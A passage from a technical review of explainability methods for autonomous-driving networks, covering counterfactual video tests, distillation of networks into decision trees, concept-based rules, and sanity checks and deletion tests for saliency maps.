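Nobody can record what would have happened on a real street if a car had driven differently, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same situation. Each of their 186 cases has three runs. In the first, the car follows its original path and an event occurs, such as a vehicle pulling out or cutting in. In the second, the event stays the same but the car speeds up, slows down or stops, which gives the correct counterfactual, $P$. In the third, the car moves as in the second run but the event never happens, which gives a comparison video, $U$. They then scored a generated video by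 its similarity to $P$ relative to $U$. A score of 1 means it matches $P$, 0 means it matches $U$, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both.

For example, suppose $P$ and $U$ have a similarity of 0.90, and a generated video has a similarity of 0.80 to $P$ and 0.86 to $U$. The video's preference for $P$ is 0.80 − 0.86 = −0.06. This preference is 0.10 for $P$ itself and −0.10 for $U$, so the video's score is (−0.06 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.2.

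Vista scored 0.38 or 0.33 overall, depending on the image network used to measure similarity, and the world model DrivingWorld scored 0.31 or 0.24. Their videos were therefore closer to the world in which nothing happened. The clearest test was the vehicle from the side street, which the history did not reveal. Scores for that event were between 0.23 and 0.29. The videos looked fluent, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a reconstruction.

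Zhang and colleagues then supplied the missing evidence. Their software estimates the distance of everything in the real recording, redraws the scene from where the camera would have been, and has the world model fill in only the gaps. Without any retraining, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The improvement isn't surprising, since the software copies the vehicle into the picture, but it supports their diagnosis. However, the score still reached about 0.6 when they copied in a similar event from another case, although the images as a whole matched the correct video far less well. The score is therefore a more reliable measure of whether a video contains the right kind of event than of whether it contains the correct event.

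Simulated images also differ from the recordings used to train both models, which may have lowered the models' scores. The more serious limit for investigators is that each test covers only one second, and the other road users follow a fixed script. Over a longer period, real road users would react to the car. A pedestrian who would have stopped when the car slowed down keeps walking in the reconstructed video, so the video could show a collision that would never have happened.

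## Translating a network into a readable model

An assessor has to judge how a network will behave in scenes that nobody has recorded yet. A heat map explains the network's output only for the image it was computed from, while a surrogate for the whole network, such as a decision tree, would also apply to new images.

The main advantage of a readable model is that software can prove statements about it that hold for every possible input. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, translated a network that played a simplified version of the video game Pong into a decision tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, found a way for it to lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss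 it. The researchers added a node, and the solver proved that the revised tree never loses from any permitted starting position. The checks took less than five seconds.

Proofs about neural networks take much longer than proofs about decision trees. For the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could change before the player's action changed. This took under three seconds per game position for a tree. For a comparable network, Reluplex, a program for verifying neural networks, needed between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

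But these proofs apply only to the tree. The losing case in simplified Pong did not occur with the original network, and Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had others. They could let the tree play instead of the network, but an engineer who keeps the network in the car needs to know how closely the tree matches it.

### The training objective

To translate a network $f$, the software looks for the tree that disagrees least often with the network's outputs on a large set of inputs $D$:

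$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}_d} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\bigl[T(x) \neq f(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_d$ is the set of trees with at most $d$ levels, and the bracket counts 1 for each disagreement. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses this objective with 100,000 recorded actions of a trained network and measures fidelity on 20,000 others. Researchers call this procedure distillation, and often call the network the teacher and the copy the student.

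The true labels do not appear in the formula. If a network mistakes people on electric scooters for pedestrians, a good surrogate makes the same mistake, and an engineer may find the responsible rule by reading the tree. A tree trained on the true labels might learn to recognise the riders, which would hide the network's mistake.

Finding the best possible tree is very hard, so the software usually builds the tree one question at a time. It tries questions such as "is the pedestrian closer than 12 metres?" and keeps the one that best separates the network's Stop outputs from its Go outputs. It then does the same within each of the two groups the question creates, until the tree reaches its maximum depth. Every path from the top to the bottom of the tree can be read as a rule.

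A single decision tree has to match the network on inputs from the whole range of driving, while LIME's formula only has to match it near one image.

### Fidelity in rare situations

Because the objective counts all disagreements equally, common situations dominate it. Suppose a tree gives the same output as a Stop or Go network on 98% of 10,000 test frames, so the two disagree on 200. In 100 of the frames, a parked car partly hides a pedestrian, and 60 of the 200 disagreements occur in these frames. The fidelity for hidden pedestrians and for everything else is then

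$$\frac{100 - 60}{100} = 40\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9{,}900 - 140}{9{,}900} \approx 98.6\%$$

If the disagreements were spread evenly, only about two of them would involve a hidden pedestrian. An assessor who reads the tree's rule for hidden pedestrians is therefore relying on a rule that the network breaks more often than it follows. Proving that the tree stops for every hidden pedestrian would not help, because the network would still output Go in 60 of these 100 frames.

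The training procedure does little to prevent this. Correcting all 60 disagreements would raise overall fidelity only from 98% to 98.6%, so a tree of limited size may reach higher fidelity by using its nodes for ordinary scenes. Overall fidelity can also be high simply because one output is common. If the network outputs Go on 95% of frames, a tree that always outputs Go has a fidelity of 95%.

Engineers can report fidelity separately for cases such as hidden pedestrians, night scenes and roadworks. This would expose the problem in the example, but only if someone had thought to label the hidden pedestrians.

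### Soft decision trees

An ordinary tree asks about one variable at a time, which works badly for images because a single pixel means so little. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, let every node look at the whole image instead. Node $i$ has a filter $w_i$, with one weight per pixel, and a bias $b_i$. It sends the image $x$ to the right with probability

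$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta (x w_i + b_i)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf $\ell$ at the bottom holds a fixed list of class probabilities $Q^\ell$. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to a leaf gives $P^\ell(x)$, the probability of ending up there. Training adjusts all filters and leaves together to minimise

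$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x) \sum_k t_k \log Q^\ell_k$$

where $t_k$ is the target probability for class $k$. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm, which would have to be taken of a negative number. This version follows the description in the text.) A penalty encourages each node to use both of its branches, because training otherwise tended to get stuck with nodes that sent nearly everything one way.

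To explain an output, a reader follows the most probable path and looks at the filters along it. In a tree trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one node only had to distinguish 3 from 8. Its filter responded to ink in the two places where strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all the leaves gave slightly better accuracy, but Frosst and Hinton decided against it because every explanation would then involve every filter in the tree.

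The network classified 99.21% of the MNIST test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's outputs. The network's outputs improved the tree's accuracy, but the tree is not purely a translation of the network because it also learned from the true labels. Frosst and Hinton reported accuracy rather than fidelity, but their figures imply that the network and the tree trained on the mixture agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the images. On a dataset of letters described by simple measurements, the tree reached 81.0% and its teacher, a group of networks, reached 95.9%, so they disagreed on at least 14.9% of the examples.

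MNIST is also an easy case, because the digits are centred and similar in size. A filter that detects ink in a fixed place works for digits, but a pedestrian can be anywhere in a street image and at any distance. Classifying cropped traffic signs is probably the perception task closest to MNIST.

Some networks can be translated with perfect fidelity. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network directly into an equivalent soft tree instead of training one on the network's outputs. The method works for ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions. It made verification up to 21 times as fast for a simulated car that has to get up a hill, and twice as fast for balancing a pole on a cart. A car could keep driving with the network while engineers verify the tree, since both always choose the same action.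 However, each node of the tree tests a weighted sum of inputs, which may be readable for the handful of variables in these tasks but hardly for the pixels of a camera image.

### Rule extraction and explanatory graphs

Zablocki and colleagues mention methods, dating back to 2001, that turn networks into sets of rules. One approach works through the network layer by layer. The software first describes the output with rules about the neurons in the last hidden layer, for example "if neuron 12 is above 0.7, then Stop". It then describes each of those conditions with rules about the layer before, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into each other and deletes any that are redundant or contradictory. The number of rules can grow quickly with each layer, and for a camera network the final rules would be about pixels.

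An explanatory graph describes what the filters of a convolutional network have learned. One filter may respond to several different things, such as a head and a wheel, so the method separates its responses into patterns and makes each pattern a node in the graph. It connects patterns in neighbouring layers that tend to appear together in a stable arrangement. The graph gives an overview of how the network represents object parts, but it isn't a surrogate, because it can't process an image to produce an output that could be compared with the network's. Zablocki and colleagues describe a related method that extracts concepts from a network and builds a causal model to measure how strongly each concept affects the output.

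### Copying a network that drives

Copying a driving network is harder than copying a classifier because each action affects what the car encounters next. If a decision tree steers slightly differently from the network it copies, the car drifts into positions the network never reached, and the tree has no examples of what to do there.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound on how much worse a tree can perform than the network it copies. Suppose the tree disagrees with the network in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the network encounters, and each of the $n$ steps in a drive adds a penalty of at most 1. The tree's total penalty can then exceed the network's by up to $n^2 \varepsilon$. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the tree makes a mistake in about one drive in ten. In the worst case, every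 later step in that drive also goes wrong, so the average extra penalty is up to 10 per drive. It would be only 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by collecting the situations that the tree itself gets into:

1. The network drives, and the software records each situation and the network's action.
2. The software trains a tree on these records.
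3. The tree drives. For every situation it reaches, the software records what the network would have done.
4. The software adds the new records to the old ones and trains a new tree on all of them.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps many times and keeps the best tree.

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. Many networks trained by trial and reward estimate $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If $V(s)$ is the value of the network's own choice, VIPER gives the situation the weight

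$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

On an empty road, the best action might be worth 50 and the worst 49, giving a weight of 1. With a pedestrian ahead, the values might be 50 and −50, giving a weight of 100. VIPER draws the second situation 100 times as often when it trains the next tree. A small tree therefore uses its nodes for the situations where the choice of action matters most.

In Atari Pong, the smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. A tree with 127 nodes came within one point of the maximum score of 21.

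Bastani and colleagues also constructed a game in which a copy that agrees more with the network plays worse. The network moves left along a row of positions and steps down just before the end to collect a reward. A copy that always moves left agrees with the network everywhere except at that one position, but it misses the reward. A copy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches another reward of nearly the same size. Fidelity to the network and performance are therefore different goals, and researchers who distil driving networks mostly report performance.

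An engineer who wants an explanation should care about both. VIPER's weights could help in the example of the hidden pedestrians, where agreement matters most. On the other hand, Li and colleagues object that the network may never encounter some of the situations that DAgger and VIPER add, and that these still shape the tree. They let the network do all the driving and train the tree to minimise

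$$\sum_{s \in D} -A\bigl(s, T(s)\bigr) + \alpha\, \mathbf{1}\bigl[T(s) \neq f(s)\bigr]$$

where $A$ is the advantage, the amount by which an action is better or worse than what the network would be expected to achieve, and $\alpha$ sets how much plain disagreement counts. In Atari Pong, a simpler version without the second term scored about as well as VIPER. But the situations its tree got into were much more like the network's own, with a difference of 0.09 on a statistical measure, compared with 0.34 for VIPER. A good score is thus weak evidence that a tree behaves like the network it copies.

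### How large a readable tree can be

Trees with high fidelity or performance are often too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* take 50 input variables and have about 1,800 decision nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Software can verify trees of this size, and engineers can count how often each variable appears. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep trees like those VIPER produces are not interpretable in the stricter sense, because a person cannot work through the computation.

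Smaller trees can lose a lot of fidelity. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves distilled from a network that switches connections in a power grid. The tree's action matched the network's top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and was among its top three in 99.9%. Top-three agreement may be good enough for running a grid, where several actions can be about equally good. It may not be enough for a car, where the action ranked second after "brake" could be "keep going".

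An engineer can also read only the path that one situation takes through a large tree. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe this path in words. In simple simulated worlds, people who read these descriptions were better at predicting what the software would do next. However, each explanation again covers only one situation, which gives up the main advantage of translation.

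### Why camera networks resist translation

The networks in these examples mostly choose actions based on a few dozen variables. A perception network is much harder to translate, largely because its input is pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 48,211 is brighter than 0.6, then Stop" doesn't refer to anything in traffic, and it stops working when a pedestrian takes a step to the left. Bastani and colleagues translated a network that played Atari Pong from images, but they gave the decision tree the positions and movements of the ball and the paddle, extracted from those images. The tree can therefore explain where the paddle moves but not how the network finds the ball, and finding objects is a perception network's whole task.

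Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most verification needs such variables anyway. Their answer is fair for a planner that already receives a list of objects, but in a car with separate modules it doesn't cover the perception network.

Zablocki and colleagues give two further reasons why driving networks are hard to translate. Trees and rule sets have less capacity than deep networks, so some disagreement between the translated model and the network is inevitable. Most translation methods were also designed for classification, whereas a driving network may output a steering angle. A tree can only output as many different angles as it has leaves, unless the leaves contain formulas. Bastani and colleagues built a tree with 9,757 nodes to copy a network that controls a simulated running robot, and it still received 4% less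 reward than the network. Object detectors are even further from classification because the number of boxes they output varies.

### Rules about concepts

A possible solution is to write the rules about things that people have names for, such as heads, wheels and stripes, and to find these in the network's inner layers. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, argue that such rules can express what a heat map cannot. For example, highlighting all the windows of a building does not show whether they are above each other, as in a tower, or side by side, as in a bungalow. A heat map also cannot show that the absence of something mattered. Their method has five steps:

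1. People choose concepts and mark them in a few hundred images.
2. For each concept $c$, the software trains a simple detector on the output of one of the network's layers. It reports the concept wherever $\langle v_c, v \rangle > t_c$, where $v$ is the list of activations at one place in the image, $v_c$ a learned list of weights, and $t_c$ a threshold.
3. The software runs these detectors on new images, takes the centre of each region they find, and writes down facts such as "part A is a nose" and "part A is above part B".
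4. It records whether the network accepted or rejected each image.
5. A program for inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples, searches for rules that cover the accepted images and exclude the rejected ones.

Rabold and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of faces, with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their proper places or mixed up. Three image networks learned to tell the two kinds apart with more than 99% accuracy. For VGG16, the program learned that a picture is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The program needed only 100 example images. On 1,998 test images, the rules for the three networks had fidelities between 99.05% and 99.75%.

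These figures are weak evidence that the rule reflects what the network learned. The networks were right on more than 99% of the pictures, so anyone who knew how the researchers had made the pictures could have written the correct rule without looking at a network and also got a fidelity above 99%. The experiment does show that the method can produce a short and sensible rule. To show that the rule reflects what the network learned, researchers would need to test a network with a known fault and get a rule that reveals it.

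Rabold and colleagues also acknowledge that the chosen concepts may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose engineers mark heads, arms and legs, but the network relies on zebra crossings. The rules would leave out the stripes, yet their fidelity could still be high if nearly all pedestrians in the test images are on crossings. The researchers suggest starting with a much larger set of concepts, since the rule-learning program is good at filtering out irrelevant ones, or letting software search for concepts, though these may be harder to name.

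Some theory supports using the inner layers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that can efficiently turn a network into a decision tree if simple weighted sums of the network's internal values reveal the tree's intermediate steps. Learning a tree from inputs and outputs alone is much harder in general. Experiments must determine whether perception networks meet this condition for concepts that matter in traffic.

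In the doctoral thesis *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, Schwalbe (2022) adapted the concept detectors to large object-detection networks and high-resolution images, created concept labels for two realistic driving-related datasets, and tested the detectors on them. The thesis proposes readable surrogates built on such concepts, and includes the work on faces. It also uses the concepts to check a network against rules that people have written, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". If the concept detector finds eyes where the network reports no obstacle, the network may have missed a person. The rules do not have to describe the whole network, so this check avoids the problem of fidelity, but it can only find violations of rules that someone has thought of.

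### Translations of driving networks

Several studies have distilled networks for driving tasks, one shortly before the review by Zablocki and colleagues was revised and the others since. In nearly all of them, the network received ready-made variables, such as positions and speeds supplied by a simulator.

Li and colleagues translated a network that drives a simulated car to a destination while pedestrians wander across the road into decision trees. The network takes about 200 input variables, including distances measured by 64 laser beams in front of the car, but no camera images. It earned an average reward of 16.57, compared with 16.05 for the best tree and 15.42 for a tree trained by plain copying. These differences are small, since rewards varied by about 7 from drive to drive. The researchers did not report fidelity for this task. They found that their tree relied more on obstacles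 straight ahead than the plain copy did, but it is unclear which of the two describes the network.

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) distilled networks into decision trees for four simulated driving tasks, to compare the trees with their own method. In a lane-keeping task with 12 variables, the network scored 478. A tree with 256 leaves, trained only on the network's own drives, scored −359, while a tree with 16 leaves, trained with DAgger, scored 395. The choice of training situations therefore mattered far more than the size of the tree. In another task, on a circular road with several lanes, the DAgger tree scored 1,249 and the network 1,012. A tree that scores so much higher than the network must often act differently from it, unless the tree was distilled from one of the network's better training runs.

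*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) studies the only driving network in this group that received images. These were simple overhead drawings of the traffic made by a simulator, not camera images. The researchers distilled the network into a much smaller one that receives 24 numbers describing the vehicles' positions and speeds. The smaller model is still a neural network, so nobody can read it, but its short input makes it easier to search for counterfactuals. The software changes the positions and speeds until the smaller network chooses a different action, then draws the new scene and gives it to the original network as input.

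This last step also tests fidelity on altered scenes. The original network switched to the intended action in 87% to 97% of cases on a simulated motorway and 61% to 87% at a roundabout, depending on how it had been trained. The network with the lowest figure had a student that earned at least 89% of its reward at the roundabout. So even a student that drives nearly as well as its teacher can mispredict the teacher's response in almost four out of ten altered scenes. Samadi and colleagues could discard these failures because they checked each counterfactual on the original network, but a person reading rules from a surrogate has no such check.

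Distilled control policies from 2026 also use few variables. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, mention cars as a motivation, but they distill a network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree. The network receives four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. The tree also receives a fifth, which combines the pole's angle and rotation speed. The researchers added random disturbances while the network was in control so that the tree would learn how to recover. With seven levels, the tree kept the pole up in all 50 trials.

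However, the tree could choose from only a limited number of force levels, so it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the network made small, smooth corrections. In a car, such switching would be uncomfortable and wear out the steering. Al-Tamari and Kadour write that the pole swung between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but a trial in their setup ends when the pole reaches 0.209 radians, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

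| Study | Input of the network | Readable or smaller model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 200 variables, no camera | Tree with the same input | 97% of the network's reward |
| Paleja and colleagues, lane keeping | 12 variables, no camera | Tree with the same input | Score of 395, network 478 |
| Samadi and colleagues | Simulated drawings from above | Small network with 24 variables | 61% to 97% of counterfactuals also worked on the original network |
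| Al-Tamari and Kadour | 4 variables, no camera (pole on a cart) | Tree with one extra variable | Success in all 50 trials |

These studies show that translation can work for planning and control when the variables are already meaningful. They are weak evidence about perception, because a simulator supplied those variables.

### Trees trained to drive

Paleja and colleagues train a tree to drive by reinforcement learning, without copying a network. They distilled trees only for comparison. Because the trained tree itself controls the car, it is not a translation, and there is no need to check its fidelity to a network.

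Training a tree this way is difficult because a yes-or-no question has no useful gradient. Each node therefore starts with a weight for every variable. When the tree makes a decision, the software uses only the variable with the largest weight and converts the result to yes or no. When it adjusts the weights, it calculates the gradient as if the choice had been gradual, so the node can still switch to another variable during training. Each leaf contains a short formula for steering or acceleration, which avoids the abrupt jumps of a tree with fixed outputs.

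In the lane-keeping task, these trees scored 438 with one variable per leaf and 477 with all variables in each leaf, compared with 478 for the large network. On the circular road with several lanes, a tree with 269 parameters scored 1,281, while the network scored 1,012 with 83,458 parameters. The researchers also demonstrated a tree in a scenario with 14 small robot cars.

Making a tree readable only after training worked much worse. A soft tree scored 465 in the lane-keeping task, but its score fell to −43,526 when the researchers reduced each node to a test of a single variable.

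If a decision tree drove the car, an assessor could read the actual rules for steering and braking. But the trees in these experiments receive the car's position in the lane as a number. In a real car, a perception network would have to compute that number from camera images, and the tree's rules would not explain how it did so.

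## Do post-hoc explanations describe the network?

Paleja and colleagues did not need to check whether their tree matched a network, because the tree itself drove the simulated car. Sceptics want all high-stakes systems to work this way. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known version of their argument. She treats an explanation as a separate model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. An explanation that matched the original on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with a network 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% it gets wrong has no reason to trust either model.

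Rudin also points out that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its outputs, found that the formula depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. The same could happen with a pedestrian detector that responds to body shape. If nearly everyone in the test images is on a zebra crossing, a decision tree with the rule "stripes, so pedestrian" would have high fidelity, and engineers would try to fix a fault the detector doesn't have.

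She also criticizes saliency maps. For one photograph of a husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers who print only the map for the correct class hide this problem.

Rudin's 90% argument works well against surrogates, including LIME's local formula, but less well against explanations that don't try to reproduce the network. For example, "The output changed from Stop to Go when the light turned green" can be entirely true, even though it is only a partial explanation. Rudin also assumes that a network with a perfectly faithful explanation would be readable, but the exact trees of Chang and colleagues are a counterexample. They match the network on every input, yet with camera images each node would still test a weighted sum of pixels.

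### Driving systems designed to explain themselves

Rudin proposes building readable models from the start instead. She has good evidence that this loses little accuracy when the inputs are meaningful variables, such as a person's age or the maintenance record of a power cable. Individual pixels are not meaningful in this way, and she acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her example for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, called prototypes. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the head resembles a stored sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

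But the prototype layer sits at the end of an ordinary deep network, so a reader can see which stored image of a bird's head the network matched, but not whether colour or shape made the two similar. A photograph of one bird is also much easier to explain this way than a street scene with thirty road users.

The most advanced attempt for driving is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. Engineers insert this module into the middle of an existing planner, where it converts the planner's internal features into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, and the car can display them as it drives. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130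 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two cases from tests of an experimental planner in a real car. In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and a display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. In the other, the car stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The display suggested otherwise, and later analysis confirmed that a backup safety system had stopped the car.

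Tomov, one of the developers, calls these explanations causally faithful because the concepts directly determine what the car does. That is an advantage over a heat map. But the explanations are faithful to the planner that contains the module. The developers trained CW-Net to imitate existing planners' decisions, so it explains an original planner only as far as the two agree. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners, but planners that perform similarly can make different decisions, as the distilled Pong players showed.

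Concept models can also leak information. For example, the score for "close to cyclist" might be slightly higher on wet roads, and the last part of the network could learn to use that difference. De Santis, a researcher quoted in MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, warns that such models may use concepts nobody knows about. An assessor would want a test for leakage before relying on the display. The display also does not explain why the earlier layers produced the concept "stopped vehicle" on an empty road, so an engineer who wants to fix that error still has to explain a perception network.

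NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 outputs a written explanation alongside its planned path, such as moving left for more clearance from construction cones. Tomov objects that natural-language explanations can be easy to understand but inaccurate. Engineers could check this explanation by erasing the cones from the video. If the planned path still moves left, the cones were not the reason, or at least not the only one.

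Researchers have made progress in designing readable planners, where the useful concepts have names, but they still need to explain how a network gets from pixels to those concepts.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this minimum requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They had noticed that some maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a photograph without using a network or training data.

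One experiment replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps for the same images. The randomisation started at the output layer and moved towards the input until no trained weights remained. A second version randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. The original and recomputed maps were compared by eye and with four numerical measures, such as the correlation between their pixel rankings.

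In another experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until each had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that reflects what a network has learned about digits should look very different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

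| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, outline of the object stayed | Signs changed, outline stayed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still highlighted |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to make it sharper, also failed.

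Integrated Gradients had a mixed result because, with a black baseline, it always gives black pixels a score of zero. For a white digit on a black background, the map is therefore shaped like the digit even if the gradients are random. Randomising the top layers was enough to scramble the signs of the scores, but a display that shows only their size hides this. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

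These results cast doubt on some of the evidence from driving. In Nogueira and colleagues' comparison on KITTI images, guided backpropagation ranked first because its brightest point was usually inside the object's box. Apparently, a method can be good at finding objects while depending very little on what the network has learned. VisualBackProp would fail the early steps of the top-down experiment because its design ignores the last three layers of PilotNet.

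Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### The objection that the test images were too simple

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the experiments were unfair to guided backpropagation. When an image contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps then look alike even if the method is good. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

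They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. In another task, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps for each network highlighted the object it had to name, and the plain input gradient did equally well.

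This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on the trained weights. The objection also matters for driving, because a street scene with many objects is more like the paired photographs than like a digit on an empty background. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, and they presented example maps instead of similarity scores. On the original images, an engineer still could not use guided backpropagation to tell a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests and conclude that passing them may be too easy to show which method is better. They suggest comparing methods on specific tasks with known answers, much as Petsiuk and colleagues did when they placed coloured dots next to fire hydrants.

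### Randomisation tests for object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues repeated the tests on three detectors of everyday objects. They used guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. They explained both the class of each detection and the coordinates of its box, and randomised the weights a quarter at a time, starting with the last layers.

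They then rated the maps for 15 detections on six visual criteria. A combination of detector and method lost points if, for example, the map for the random detector still highlighted only the object in question, or if it resembled the output of an edge detector. The best possible score was 7:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
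| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad did not change any of the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the choice of detector matters more than the choice of saliency method.

Their own results partly undermine this. Guided backpropagation differs from the input gradient only in how it treats ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The score of 7 for guided backpropagation is therefore a score for the input gradient, which had already passed the tests on classifiers. For Faster R-CNN, the method made a large difference. Its maps also contained a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random, which lowered the scores.

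The ratings are subjective, too, and Padmanabhan and colleagues draw different conclusions from different measures. In their results, they count every method as passing the weight test because the maps' appearance and their scores on a standard measure of image similarity both changed, but in their conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 passes. They ran the shuffled-label test only on a version of SSD that finds marine debris in sonar images, and no method failed it.

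The study is weak evidence that some detectors are easier to explain than others. It does give engineers a good reason to run the weight test on the detector they will actually put in the car, with the saliency method they plan to use. (It did not include D-RISE or ODAM, which were designed for detectors.)

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Deletion tests, which Zhao and Chan used to compare ODAM with D-RISE, measure whether a map marks the pixels that matter. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which software blacks out the 10% of image pixels that are brightest in the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and records the network's probability for the chosen class each time.

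A quick fall in the probability is evidence for the map, but as with occlusion, the probability may also fall because the altered image looks strange. Suppose the probability for "pedestrian" drops from 0.95 to 0.40 when the software removes the tenth of the pixels that are brightest on the map, and to 0.55 when it removes a random tenth in patches of the same size. Random removal accounts for 0.40 of the 0.55 drop, so only the remaining 0.15 is evidence for the map. A deletion score is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

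In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest from all the training and test images, then training a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. But the test now examines a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a steering network relies on the left lane line, and the map correctly shows this. A new network trained without the left line can learn to use the right one. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and the correct map gets a bad score. Retraining for each method and each amount of removal also takes a lot of computation.

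A later test, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original network and fills the removed pixels with a noisy mixture of their neighbours. This makes the holes less conspicuous and their outlines harder to recognise. The outlines matter because a pedestrian-shaped hole could be enough for the network to detect a pedestrian. When most of the image has been removed, though, the filled-in picture is a blur that doesn't look like a normal camera image either.

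Elisha and colleagues found the same trends whether they blacked out the pixels, blurred them or replaced them with noise. This makes comparisons between methods somewhat more trustworthy, although all three replacements are artificial and could share the same bias.

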